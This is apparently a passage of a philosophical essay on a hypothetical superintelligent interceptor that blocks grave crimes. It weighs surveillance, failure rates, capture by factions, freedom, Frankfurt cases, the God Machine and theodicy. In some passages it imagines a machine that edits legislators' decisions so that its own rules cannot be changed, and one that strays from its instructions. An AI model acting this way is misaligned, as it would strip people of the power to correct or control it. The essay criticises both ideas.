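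Even this system would not wait until the last moment. Bostrom wants it to catch people who begin preparing mass destruction, and a response unit needs time to arrive. In the arson case, an officer would probably speak to the man when he bought the petrol. Watching everyone would make early prevention gentler, because officers would question the man instead of jailing him, but they would still step in before Friday night.

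Bostrom names several dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or ways of life. People who know that everything is on record may become guarded and conventional. A world government strong enough to impose the system everywhere would also be a single point of failure, because a faction that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

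A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off until a threat appeared. Bostrom considers this because construction would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. But the system would be ready for the next government that wanted to misuse it, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development need not continue. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because even a few such people would be too many if a single attack could kill millions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon that destructive whatever the penalty, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide, though that number is a guess. The second objection is more promising, since delaying a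 few dangerous inventions could be much less intrusive than watching everyone.

### Whose rules, and who gets a say

An interceptor also needs a list of acts to block. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold worry that safe AI might have to police human values, becoming an "ethical overlord" so skilful that people never notice its restrictions. They ask whether anyone wants to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", but also point out that losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. Some restrictions, such as a block on arson, are easy to defend, but people would struggle to challenge a mistaken one they hadn't noticed.

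In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes designing a superintelligence to doubt its own judgement, avoid disruption, and seek the approval of people and of differently designed AI systems before acting. Avoiding disruption is a reason to leave the arsonist alone for most of the week. Seeking approval is harder to combine with waiting, because the last moment leaves no time for a consultation or a court hearing. The superintelligence would have to get its rules approved beforehand and let others review each intervention afterwards. Yudkowsky's later suggestion of a few rules that everyone can understand would make approval and review easier.

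### When the interceptor fails

An interceptor that rarely fails can still fail often enough to matter if many people attempt attacks. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds, assuming each person tries once and the interceptor's failures are independent.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
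| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 7.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The lowest of these failure rates would be hard to confirm. The F-16 system made 1,670 test pull-ups without a failure, which shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and attackers would keep changing the conditions the system has to handle.

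Attackers could also strike at the same moment. If each drone can put out only one fire at a time, two men with matches in the same street can beat it. Others could hide their preparations, perhaps by carrying petrol in a watering can, so the interceptor would have to examine more and more ordinary behaviour. If it checks 100 actions a day by each of 8 billion people and wrongly blocks one in a billion, it will stop 800 harmless acts every day.

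Attackers with AI of their own are a harder problem. Schwitzgebel argues that one superintelligence may be unable to foresee what another will do, because predicting it might require carrying out all of the other's reasoning. If both are using their full capacity and responding to each other, neither may be able to do this in time. The interceptor could still win by being faster or better placed, but it could no longer know when its last safe moment would be. It would have to step in earlier, as the car's safety filter does when the road might be icy.

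Drones may also fail together. For example, a faulty update could disable all of them at once, and anyone who noticed could attack before somebody fixed it. The damage would be worse if people had stopped locking their doors and governments had closed fire stations because they trusted the interceptor.

A much simpler system in Spain shows some of these weaknesses. Men accused of attacking a woman and ordered by a court to keep away from her wear GPS bracelets, which alert the authorities if they come too close, according to The Irish Times' *Spanish political storm over bracelet system to protect women from violence* (2025). Reuters reported that a change of network provider had wiped tracking data needed for an unspecified number of criminal cases. The prosecution service, the Fiscalía General del Estado, replied in *Aclaraciones de la Fiscalía sobre los dispositivos de control a agresores*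 (2025) that the devices had worked and the women had been protected throughout.

That November the monitoring system broke down, and the government activated a separate protocol to protect the women, according to Orain's *The Ministry of Equality has been forced to activate the protection protocol* (2025). The minister said no victim had been left helpless. The following January the government approved a new contract for bracelets with longer battery life and phones with non-removable SIM cards, according to Ara's *The new restraining order control bracelets will have a longer battery life* (2026). Those improvements suggest that a flat battery or a missing SIM card might once have been enough for an attacker to evade monitoring.

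### Capture by a faction

A faction that took over an interceptor might only need to add to the list of acts it blocks, whereas one that took over a country's prisons would still need thousands of guards to obey it. Most people might not notice the change until they tried to hold a protest and the doors of the hall wouldn't open.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could stop bioterrorists and coup plotters, but could also help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time. Giving many groups their own powerful systems doesn't guarantee safety either. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the consequences depend on accountability, whether people can contest decisions, and who holds authority in practice.

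One safeguard is to divide control. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before a surveillance system can operate, and showing each official only the information they need for their decision. Suppose five parties must approve any change to an interceptor's rules, and each has a one in ten chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree, there is a 0.001 per cent chance that corrupt parties can force through a change, but a 41 per cent chance that at least one can block a necessary repair. If three votes are enough, both chances are about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume that corruption in one party doesn't make it more likely in the others, which is doubtful when a single movement can win over several institutions at once.

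### When an early layer is safer

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, distinguishes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive it. *Defense in depth* explains that if a threat has to get past every layer, the total risk is the product of its chances of getting past each one, so halving any of those chances halves the total risk.

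The same arithmetic applies to interception. Suppose 8,000 people want to release a deadly virus, and checks on laboratory supplies stop nine in ten of them before they begin, leaving 800. An interceptor that fails once in 100,000 attempts then leaves a 0.8 per cent chance that someone succeeds. Without the checks, it would have to fail only once in a million attempts to keep the chance that low.

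Layered protection works only if the layers don't fail together. If one superintelligence checks the supplies and guards the laboratory door, the same error or the same faction could disable both. The early layer should therefore work without the interceptor, as the workshop's fence and sprinklers would. Such early measures are worth having even if the interceptor has never failed, because they cost little and restrict hardly anyone.

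For catastrophic harms, early prevention restricts liberty more, but how much depends on its design. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. These measures would burden scientists and hobbyists, most of them harmless, but would not affect other people.

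At the other extreme, Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. Achieving even that ratio would require evidence about 10,000 times more likely to be found for a plotter than for anyone else, which is at least a thousand times stronger than the evidence from the suicide prediction tools. Milder versions would keep suspects away from dangerous equipment or require only suspects to wear the tags.

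A ban on home DNA machines would take one freedom from everybody, but inspectors could enforce it largely by watching the factories that make them. Letting people keep the machines until they misuse them would require watching every home that has one.

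## Whether people stay free under an interceptor

If an interceptor will always stop a hobbyist from making a virus with a DNA machine, the hobbyist is as unable to make the virus as someone who is banned from owning the machine. Similarly, in the arson case, if the interceptor at the workshop door never fails, the man is already unable to burn the workshop down on Monday, just as he would be in a cell. So it isn't obvious how waiting to intercept leaves either person freer than a ban or detention would.

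### Counting what stays open

In philosophy, negative freedom is the absence of obstacles imposed by other people. Garnett's *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (2022) quotes the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer's formula that a person is free to do something if and only if he is "unprevented" from doing it. By this standard, waiting and detention both fully remove the man's freedom to start the fire.

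The difference lies in what else he can do. Kramer and Ian Carter, another theorist of negative freedom, judge a person's overall freedom by combinations of actions as well as single ones. Garnett gives the example of someone who is free to visit the park today and free to visit the beach, but not both, because they are too far apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) uses the same idea to explain how a law can restrict people who are physically able to break it. A law against arson leaves a man able to burn down a workshop, but if the courts do their job, he can't burn it down and then spend the next year at liberty.

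Suppose the arsonist has ten options for Thursday evening and ten for Friday evening. Friday's include burning down the workshop and driving there but turning back. Both need petrol that he hasn't yet bought, as do one other Friday option and three of Thursday's. In a cell he can only read or sleep.

| What happens to him | Thursday options | Friday options | Ways to spend both evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
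| Nobody interferes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The interceptor waits at the door | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Nobody will sell him petrol | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Police detain him on both evenings | 2 | 2 | 4 |

So waiting doesn't make him any freer to burn down the workshop. It leaves him free to do nearly everything else, including turning back.

The numbers depend heavily on how we count options. If he had only ten options a night, a permanent interceptor that took away one each night would, after 31 nights, have removed a larger share of his possible sequences than two nights in a cell followed by complete freedom. With 10,000 options a night, that would take more than 400 years. Philosophers disagree about how to divide up actions and whether valuable ones should count for more, so the table supports a rough ranking at best.

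Negative freedom also doesn't depend on what people want, so an interceptor that removes the option of arson reduces everybody's freedom, including that of the great majority who would never commit it. Detention removes far more options, but only from the few people detained.

### Black and Jones

We can't tell whether the man's choices are still his own by counting his options. If he reaches the door, thinks of the person in the loft and goes home, he may seem to deserve no credit, because he couldn't have started the fire anyway.

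The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to think that he does deserve it. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather keep that hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is clearly going to decide against it. In that case he will do whatever it takes, from making a terrible threat to manipulating Jones's brain. Jones then decides on his own to do what Black wants.

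Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black's plan had no effect on him. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. He also notes that a machine could replace Black and that Nozick had used a similar example in lectures several years earlier.

The example works only because Black waits. If he had hypnotised Jones on Monday, Jones would not be responsible for obeying on Friday. If an interceptor waits as Black does, a man who turns back at the workshop door has decided for himself to spare his former partner, even if the interceptor never fails.

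Critics object that Black has no suitable way to know when to step in. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other, which would give Black a sign. Hunt explains in *Black the Libertarian* why this doesn't satisfy libertarians, meaning philosophers who believe that earlier causes don't determine our free choices. If the twitch determines what Jones will choose, the example assumes that he can be responsible for a determined choice, which libertarians deny. If it doesn't, Jones might twitch and still choose the other way, so Black can't be sure of stopping him.

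The philosopher Robert Kane makes an argument about timing that Baur (2005) finds compelling in *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism*. Suppose Jones's choice is open until he makes it. If Black waits for the choice, he is too late to prevent it, and Jones had an alternative. If Black acts beforehand, Jones is not responsible for what follows. Even a twitch that perfectly predicts Jones's choice may not help, because Jones could perhaps have avoided twitching. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" reply.

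Hunt tries to escape the dilemma with a different kind of sign. Smith plays a humiliating joke on Jones, who goes for a walk and broods about killing him. Jones is the sort of person who could decide against killing Smith only after considering sparing him, and Black's device will take over if he considers it. He never considers it and murders Smith without the device intervening. The device is triggered by a step Jones had to take before he could choose differently, so it doesn't need a sign that guarantees his choice. Jones was still able to take that step, but Hunt argues that this ability can't be what makes him responsible, since merely considering sparing Smith would not have made him any less to blame.

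An interceptor that copied Hunt's device would be harmful. To make sure that nobody decided on arson, it would have to intervene whenever the idea crossed someone's mind, so it would interfere with many people who were about to dismiss the idea.

An interceptor can prevent harm without controlling anyone's decision. Black wants to control Jones's choice, so he is too late once Jones has chosen. But an interceptor meant only to save the workshop still has about a second to act after the man decides to drop the match. It can therefore work whether or not earlier causes determine his choice.

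### The God Machine

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined the God Machine, a version of Black that watches the whole world. They favour using drugs and other biomedical means to make people behave better, but they don't count the God Machine as one of these because it doesn't improve anyone's motives.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a computer that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It acts only against gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. Just before or immediately after someone decides to commit one, it makes them change their mind or forget the whole thing. It ignores petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing something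 worse can justify it. They don't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever, but they want to know whether there is a good reason for the revulsion most people feel at the idea.

The bioethicist John Harris argues in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, and that someone who merely happens to do no evil falls short. He also compares living under the interceptor to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that it is more like living under laws, which forbid some acts and leave people free to do a vast number of others. Harris also doubts that a machine clever enough for the job would stick to its instructions. It might arrange for all future children to have neither sight nor sexual pleasure, on the grounds that both lead people into temptation.

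Harris also disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room because he wants to talk to someone there, unaware that the door is locked. Harris says the man isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept this but insist that he stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his decision. They then imagine that he could check whether the door is locked but doesn't bother, because he wants to stay. They think it would be odd if whether he stayed freely depended on something he had freely chosen not to find out.

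Harris answers that you can lose something without noticing. In one example, officials secretly cancel your passport, but you never try to travel. In another, the machine erases your knowledge of Italian while you sleep, and you die before you next need it.

Both sides can be right. Garnett distinguishes between the freedom of an action and the freedom of a person. The man in the locked room stays freely, but he isn't free to leave. Likewise, an arsonist who turns back without knowing about the interceptor turns back freely, although he was never free to start the fire.

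Matters change if he does know. The philosopher Joseph Boyle, whose argument Baur discusses, holds that people can't choose to do what they believe to be impossible. If so, a man who is certain that the match will go out can't choose to burn down the workshop, nor can he resist the temptation to do so. Young (2020) argues in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that if everybody knows the machine makes gross wrongs impossible, people seem unable to earn praise for abstaining from them.

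This is a serious problem for the argument for waiting, which relies on leaving people a real chance to change their minds. Two replies limit the problem. Frankfurt describes a man who decides to do something and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. If he acts on his original decision and not out of fear, he is still fully responsible, though other people may find it hard to tell why he acted. By the same reasoning, a man who goes home for the sake of the person in the loft deserves credit even if he knew the fire was impossible. Also, few people would be completely certain that the interceptor would stop them. If it fails one time in 20, or the man suspects that it might, he still has a decision to make.

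Keeping the interceptor secret would preserve the choice more completely, but then nobody could object to its rules.

### Blocking the decision, the act or the effect

In their main argument, Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who can't accept that a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. They think any good in being free to cause such suffering is tiny compared with the harm to the victim. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, agrees that people who prize the "freedom to fall" still have to explain why it should outweigh the value of everyone behaving well.

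The argument gives a convincing reason to stop arson, but a much weaker one to do it by altering the arsonist's mind. If foam on the doorstep were equally reliable, it would save the man in the loft just as well, so changing the arsonist's decision would be unnecessary, like Lazar's eleventh unit of harm.

Young doubts that the God Machine is intelligible, given how philosophers usually understand the links between beliefs, desires, intentions and actions. The arson case suggests that an apparently tiny adjustment could turn out to be a large one. If the machine deletes only the man's decision to drop the match, he still wants revenge and still believes that a fire would provide it, so he will probably make the same decision again a moment later. If it deletes his desire for revenge, it may also have to alter his memories of the quarrel. If it makes him forget the whole episode, he will find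 himself outside his former partner's door at night with no idea why he is there.

Counting options doesn't fully explain what is wrong with such adjustments. In one of Garnett's examples, A has secretly implanted a chip in B's brain that can change how strongly B wants things. B is 99 per cent likely to choose one option until A activates the chip, which makes B 99 per cent likely to choose another. Kramer and Carter believe that this kind of control reduces B's freedom, but Garnett argues that their theory can't explain why. On their theory, not wanting to do something is not an obstacle to doing it, so a very decent person is free to commit arson even though she almost certainly won't. By the same reasoning, B's new preference is not an obstacle to choosing the first option.

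Garnett concludes that freedom requires the absence of both obstacles and coercion, including this sort of manipulation. So a machine that made the arsonist want to go home might close off fewer options than a guard at the door and still be worse for his freedom. Telling him that someone is asleep upstairs may also change what he wants, but only by giving him a reason.

| What the interceptor blocks | In the arson case | What the man can still do |
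|---|---|---|
| The decision | A machine makes him change his mind | Act on whatever decision the machine leaves him with |
| The bodily act | A guard holds his wrist | Decide to drop the match, and try to |
| The effect | Foam smothers the flame | Decide to drop the match, and drop it |

Blocking the effect leaves the most of a person's agency intact. Someone who tries to start a fire still makes his own decision and acts on it, but the fire doesn't start.

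Foam also leaves the least time, because it has to work after the match has landed. When someone is in the loft, it is probably the best choice only if it is as reliable as seizing the arsonist's wrist. Other crimes, such as rape, don't offer this choice. The act itself is the harm, so an interceptor has to physically stop the attacker before he touches the victim. Late intervention can also frighten the victim. Young notes that someone who trusted the machine might feel no more than the fear people enjoy on a rollercoaster, but she would still learn that an acquaintance wanted to murder her.

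### An interceptor that does nothing

Suppose an interceptor blocks only the effects of serious violence, and people attempt so little violence that the machine sits idle for years. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that a machine with this much power takes away people's freedom whether or not it acts.

The argument comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. Pettit imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do anything he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces this idea to ancient Rome, where having a master made a person unfree. Sparrow thinks the God Machine is such a master, because the techniques it uses on would-be murderers could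 control anybody's motives for any purpose.

An interceptor that acts on matches rather than minds would have less power, but a superintelligence able to stop any match could probably also stop anyone from leaving the house. Early restraint is no better in this respect, because a superintelligence that can detain whomever it expects to offend has at least as much power over people as one that waits. Sparrow's objection applies to both, and is a reason not to let any single system have such power.

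Persson and Savulescu observe that billions of people are comfortable believing in a God who knows their every thought and could block any of their decisions. This is weak evidence that an unused power to block decisions is harmless, because people can be comfortable without being free, like a contented slave.

Carter and Kramer offer a better reply. Moen explains that on their view, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents it, and somebody else merely having the power to prevent it doesn't make the person less free. But a probability of future interference does reduce freedom, which is why even a slave with a kind master is less free than other people. For an interceptor, that probability could be substantial. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would seize and misuse it, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39 per cent.

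Pettit's supporters, known as republicans, answer that it isn't enough for interference to be unlikely. But interference can never be impossible, since a stranger could always stab you in the street. In 2019 Ingham and Lovett therefore proposed a test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on what would change if everybody learned that the powerful party would never interfere. In a society where husbands generally control their wives, such news about one husband might lead an employer to offer his wife a job, which would show that his power had been holding her back. Where nobody expects husbands to control their wives, the news would change nothing.

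By this test, an interceptor dominates people if they stay away from protests for fear that it will lock the doors, even if it has never locked any. It doesn't dominate them if they would behave the same way after learning that it never will. Critics say that the test only measures whether interference is unlikely enough to ignore, which is the standard republicans wanted to avoid. They also say that it can miss real domination, because people who gave up the idea of protesting long ago would count as free of it even though the interceptor could still stop them.

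Persson and Savulescu's comparison with law suggests another defence. In a 2012 passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they say that we already aren't free to commit serious crimes, because the law forbids them, and that the machine only makes them impossible. The comparison overlooks Rich's distinction between "shouldn't" and "can't". Persson and Savulescu later acknowledged the difference and argued that the horror of the crimes justifies making them impossible. That argument is plausible for murder, but it would not have been for breaking the marriage ban that the Lovings overturned.

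For Pettit, power doesn't dominate people if they control it well enough to make it serve their interests, so a law can restrict them without dominating them. Persson and Savulescu suggest similar control over the God Machine. An elected assembly would regularly review which acts it blocks, and could add a borderline act if people started committing it often. But the machine would always block the killing and torture of innocent people, and could never block certain other acts. If members of the assembly were about to vote to change these rules, the machine would stop them.

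This last provision defeats much of the purpose of the review. An assembly can't control a machine that edits its members' decisions about what the machine may do. The permanent lists might be wise, but if they contained a mistake, nobody could correct it.

Leaving everything to the assembly brings back Bostrom's worry about an intolerant majority. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that citizens can avoid domination by their government only if they have enough power to resist it, but that this much power also lets them dominate any individual. Sparrow adds that a country would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before it could safely trust a government with such a machine, and that a country with those advantages might not need one.

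An interceptor that can only put out fires with foam avoids some of these difficulties. It can't interfere with legislators' thinking, so an assembly can debate its rules, change them or vote to dismantle it. Even if a faction captured it, the faction would gain little power beyond control of the foam. But a superintelligence that decides for itself where to send the foam may be capable of far more, and restricting it to foam would not by itself remove its other capabilities.

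## Blocking the harm while permitting the choice

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about blocking the effects of wrongdoing without preventing the choice, because an all-powerful God could protect every victim this way and would never be too late. Yet people do burn down each other's houses, so anyone who believes in a good God has to explain why he doesn't intervene.

One explanation is the free will defence, which holds that the freedom to choose between right and wrong is so valuable that a good God would give it to people despite the risk of great harm. He could not also guarantee that they would choose well, because a guaranteed choice would not be free.

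This explains why people make bad choices, but not why those choices have to hurt anyone.

### A beam as soft as grass

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1940), in *Divine Omnipotence*, imagined a world in which God corrects every abuse of freedom as it happens. A wooden beam turns as soft as grass when somebody uses it as a weapon, and the air does not carry lies or insults. Lewis thought free will would be empty in such a world because nobody could do wrong. Carried to its conclusion, this policy would prevent even wicked thoughts, because the brain would stop working whenever someone began to form one.

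C. S. Lewis also thought that people can meet and act together only in a shared world with a fixed nature. If matter rearranged itself to suit one person's wishes, nobody else could act in that world. Wood firm enough to hold up a roof can also break a skull. Lewis allowed for rare miracles, which he compared to letting a chess opponent take back a careless move, but there would be no game if the opponent could take back every move.

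The argument that a God who blocks harmful deeds must also block the thoughts behind them is weak. If God can soften a beam swung as a weapon, he has no need to stop the thought, which injures nobody by itself. Wrongdoing would also remain possible, because a man who swings the beam at his neighbour's head has still tried to kill him. He does, however, lose the freedom to succeed. As Mawson points out, people would not be free to murder if God turned every knife to jelly before it reached its target.

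### Coincidence miracles

In 1978 the philosopher Steven Boër argued that God could let people choose freely and then use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the harm they intended. In the arson case, a gust of wind might blow out the match. Dilley (1982) named this proposal the "Boër reform" in *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* and explained that, for Boër, God can make people's attempts fail without intruding on their free will, as long as they are free to try. If Boër is right, the value of free will can't justify the suffering that wrongdoers cause, so the free will defence is irrelevant to that suffering.

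Michael Coughlan replied to Boër in 1979, and in *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987) he argued that Boër's case faces a dilemma. He also thought that a defender of God needs to show only that good outweighs evil overall. That standard is too low for an interceptor. If it could easily have saved the man in the loft but didn't, the fact that most people's lives go well would not excuse it.

God would face a dilemma over whether to let people find out that he blocks every murder. If a gun misfires by chance once in every 1,000 shots, the chance that three would-be murderers in a row all have a misfire is one in a billion. God could vary the accidents, but people would still notice that no murder ever succeeded. To keep them from noticing, he would have to interfere with their reasoning, which would not respect their freedom. If they did notice, they would lose even the freedom to try,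 as people would under a God Machine that everybody knew about.

### Stalin in a playpen

In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?*, the philosopher David Lewis (1993) compared a world without victims to a playpen. God could have kept Stalin's choices from harming anyone without Stalin ever knowing, and those choices would have been just as wicked. Lewis, an atheist trying to give the free will defence its best chance, suggested that God might have held back because freedom is more significant when more depends on it. Stalin's choices mattered partly because they were good or evil in themselves, and partly because the well-being of millions depended on them, which would not have been the case in a playpen.

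David Lewis wrote an imagined reply from God to a prisoner praying for release from the Gulag. God refuses, because if he stood ready to free the prisoner whenever Stalin did not, Stalin's choice would be less significant. Lewis found this reply uncomfortable but was unsure whether it was monstrous.

If God may reason like this, why shouldn't people also leave victims unprotected? The philosopher John Bishop suggested to David Lewis that human protection is fallible, so a wrongdoer's choices still have serious consequences, whereas almighty protection would leave too little at stake. A superintelligence might be closer to God than to a police officer in this respect. But Lewis noticed that this leaves a puzzle, because people deciding whether to rescue a victim give no weight at all to the significance of the attacker's freedom, rather than weighing it and finding that the victim matters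 more.

There is good reason to doubt that an interceptor should ever let a serious crime succeed for the sake of the criminal's freedom. If a fire brigade went from failing at one fire in ten to failing at one in a million, nobody would regret what arsonists had lost. It is hard to see why going from one in a million to zero should be different.

*God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* (2021) discusses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's bolder view that free will is more valuable if people can do dreadful things with it, and that victims gain something by "being of use" to others. The article rejects this view as morally abhorrent when the victims are people who suffered torture or slavery.

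Many important choices would remain in any case, because not all of them are between good and evil. David Lewis gives the example of a splendid painting that has slowly become covered in dirt and is now splendid in a different way. Deciding whether to clean it is a serious choice, but neither option is wicked. The arsonist can still decide whether to forgive his former partner and whether to start another business with him, and the foam on the doorstep doesn't make either decision less important.

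### Sterba's final stage

Sterba (2019), in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, divides a crime into stages, much as criminal courts do. He assumes that freedom could justify God in leaving people alone while they imagine a crime, intend it and take the first steps, or when the consequences are not very bad. But he argues that nothing justifies God in permitting the final stage of a grave crime, when the victim is about to suffer.

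Sterba relies on three moral requirements, which he thinks apply to God and people alike. In plain words, they are:

1. Prevent the gravest consequences of wrongdoing when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Don't permit those consequences just to give people benefits they would rather not have, such as the chance to comfort a rape victim.
3. Don't permit them in order to provide other benefits when there are countless harmless ways of providing the same benefits.

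Sterba argues that a good and all-powerful God would follow these rules, so nobody would suffer the gravest consequences of other people's crimes. Because people do suffer them, he concludes that no such God exists. The rules could apply to a superintelligence whether or not he is right about God.

These requirements would not apply to God and a superintelligence in quite the same way. God could know about every crime without surveillance, while a superintelligence might have to watch everybody. If that much surveillance violates people's rights, the first requirement doesn't oblige the superintelligence to carry it out.

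The requirements also provide little support for waiting. They imply that someone who can easily stop a torturer must do so before he hurts his victim, but persuading him to give up the plan a week earlier would satisfy them equally well. Sterba assumes that freedom protects the early stages, so his argument shows that the harm must be stopped before it occurs, but not that it is best to wait until the last moment.

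One of Sterba's own examples involves acting earlier. In 1998 attackers drove Matthew Shepard from a bar to a remote place, where they robbed, beat and tortured him, and he died. According to *Evil and Divine Power* (2021), Sterba suggests that God could have given the attackers' car a flat tyre before it left the car park. The flat tyre would have come before the beating, just as stopping the arsonist's car two streets away comes before the fire. It would also have been gentler than a struggle at the remote spot, and would have spared Shepard the terror of the journey.

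### When everyone knows that grave crimes fail

Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, objects that people would soon learn that planning a grave crime was useless. They would then lose the chance to develop their characters by choosing between good and evil, since only good could come of what they did.

An interceptor has hardly failed if would-be murderers give up. The worry about character is more serious, but it depends on how much the interceptor blocks. C. S. Lewis imagined a God who blocks every harm, while Sterba wants one who blocks only the worst harms. The table applies both policies to the arsonist.

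| What he tries to do | If every harm is blocked | If only the gravest harms are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that his former partner is a cheat | Nobody hears him | The former partner loses business |
| Scratch the former partner's van | The paint stays intact | The van needs a respray |
| Burn the workshop with someone asleep inside | The match goes out | The match goes out |

Under the narrower policy of blocking only the worst harms, a person can still do real harm, regret it and make amends. Children can still push each other over and see the tears that follow. Most people learn that burning someone alive is wrong without ever doing it or seeing it done, so they could presumably still learn this if such crimes stopped.

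### Bystanders who leave it to the interceptor

Reichenbach also expects that people would stop helping one another. If God always rescued the victim, and did it better than anyone else could, a passer-by would have no reason to get involved.

Sterba answers, in a passage Reichenbach quotes at length, that God could reward people for helping by intervening only partially when they don't. Suppose a passer-by sees someone abducting a child. If she tries to stop it, God makes sure she succeeds. If she walks on, God still saves the child, perhaps by having a police officer stop the car for a broken tail light, but only after the child has had a bad fright. The passer-by is then responsible for the fright. According to *Evil and Divine Power*, Sterba makes a similar argument about animals. If people fail to rescue deer from a forest fire, God sends rain, but only after the flames have singed some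 of them.

Reichenbach replies that if the remaining harm is trivial, preventing it does little for anyone's character, and if it isn't, God should not have allowed it. In another of Sterba's examples, the French navy turns back a slave ship after a bystander has failed to warn the captives. Reichenbach, who has visited the slave castles on the coast of Ghana, points out that captives there stood chained in darkness, in filth up to their knees, before they boarded a ship.

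This reply overlooks moderate harms, and people do become kinder or braver by dealing with those. But Reichenbach is right about the child. An interceptor that could free her at once but waited to give a passer-by a chance to be brave would be using her fear to teach someone else a lesson. She would rather not have been part of it, and Sterba's second requirement is based on that thought.

A superintelligence would not need to stage such lessons. If it blocked only grave violence, people would still have to look after the sick, comfort the lonely and settle quarrels like the one over the workshop. They would probably become less watchful for violence, which would matter if the interceptor broke down. Regular practice could help, like fire drills in buildings that have sprinklers.

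### Objections that depend on God

Some of the objections don't apply when a machine does the intercepting. C. S. Lewis worried that constant miracles would make nature unpredictable. According to *Evil and Divine Power*, Sterba answers that God's interventions would have their own regularity, like a law of nature. Using foam to put out a fire doesn't require this defence, because foam works by ordinary chemistry and physics.

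People would still need to predict which of their acts the interceptor would block. That is easy if it lets matches light stoves and candles but never a workshop with someone inside. If it also blocked insults, nobody could be sure beforehand which jokes it would block.

Other objections concern God's role as creator. *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* asks why God would let people form murderous intentions and then block the results, when he could have created people with different minds. Bishop (1993) explains in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence* that if free choice is compatible with determinism, God could have chosen laws of nature and a starting point from which free people would always do right. A superintelligence, like a government, would have to deal with people who already exist, so it has a reason, which a creator might not have, to block the effects of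 bad intentions.

Some believers also want God to remain hidden enough for people to doubt that he exists, which would be hard if every murder failed. This reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because nobody needs to be able to doubt that it exists, and people can hold it to account only if they know about it. *Evil and Divine Power* instead denies that God has the kind of power the argument assumes. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Hartshorne, it argues that God influences people towards goodness but doesn't manage what each of them does. This may be a good reply to Sterba, but it doesn't excuse a machine that could have stopped the harm.

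### Where the blocking would stop

Reichenbach doubts that anyone could consistently block only the gravest harms. Suppose God removes every evil that scores seven on a scale of severity. Those that score six are now the worst, so he has the same reason to remove them, and then those that score five. People who had never felt pain might find even the slightest pain horrendous. A good God would end up running the whole world, and people would have nothing left to decide.

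Severity is partly relative, as this argument assumes, but not entirely. A man who burns to death loses everything he might have done afterwards, however comfortable everyone else is. The argument also works best if blocking harm has no drawbacks. Sterba says that God should leave lesser evils alone because generally trying to prevent them would interfere with important freedoms, and Reichenbach replies that an all-powerful God could prevent them without interfering.

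A superintelligence probably could not justify blocking every harm, however small. To block lesser harms, it would have to watch people more closely, and it would stop more harmless acts by mistake. Suppose that each intervention does five units of harm through lost privacy and mistakes. Stopping a fire that would do 1,000 units of harm is clearly worthwhile, but stopping an insult that would do one unit is not. The line may be hard to draw, but the superintelligence would have a reason to leave some minor harms unblocked.

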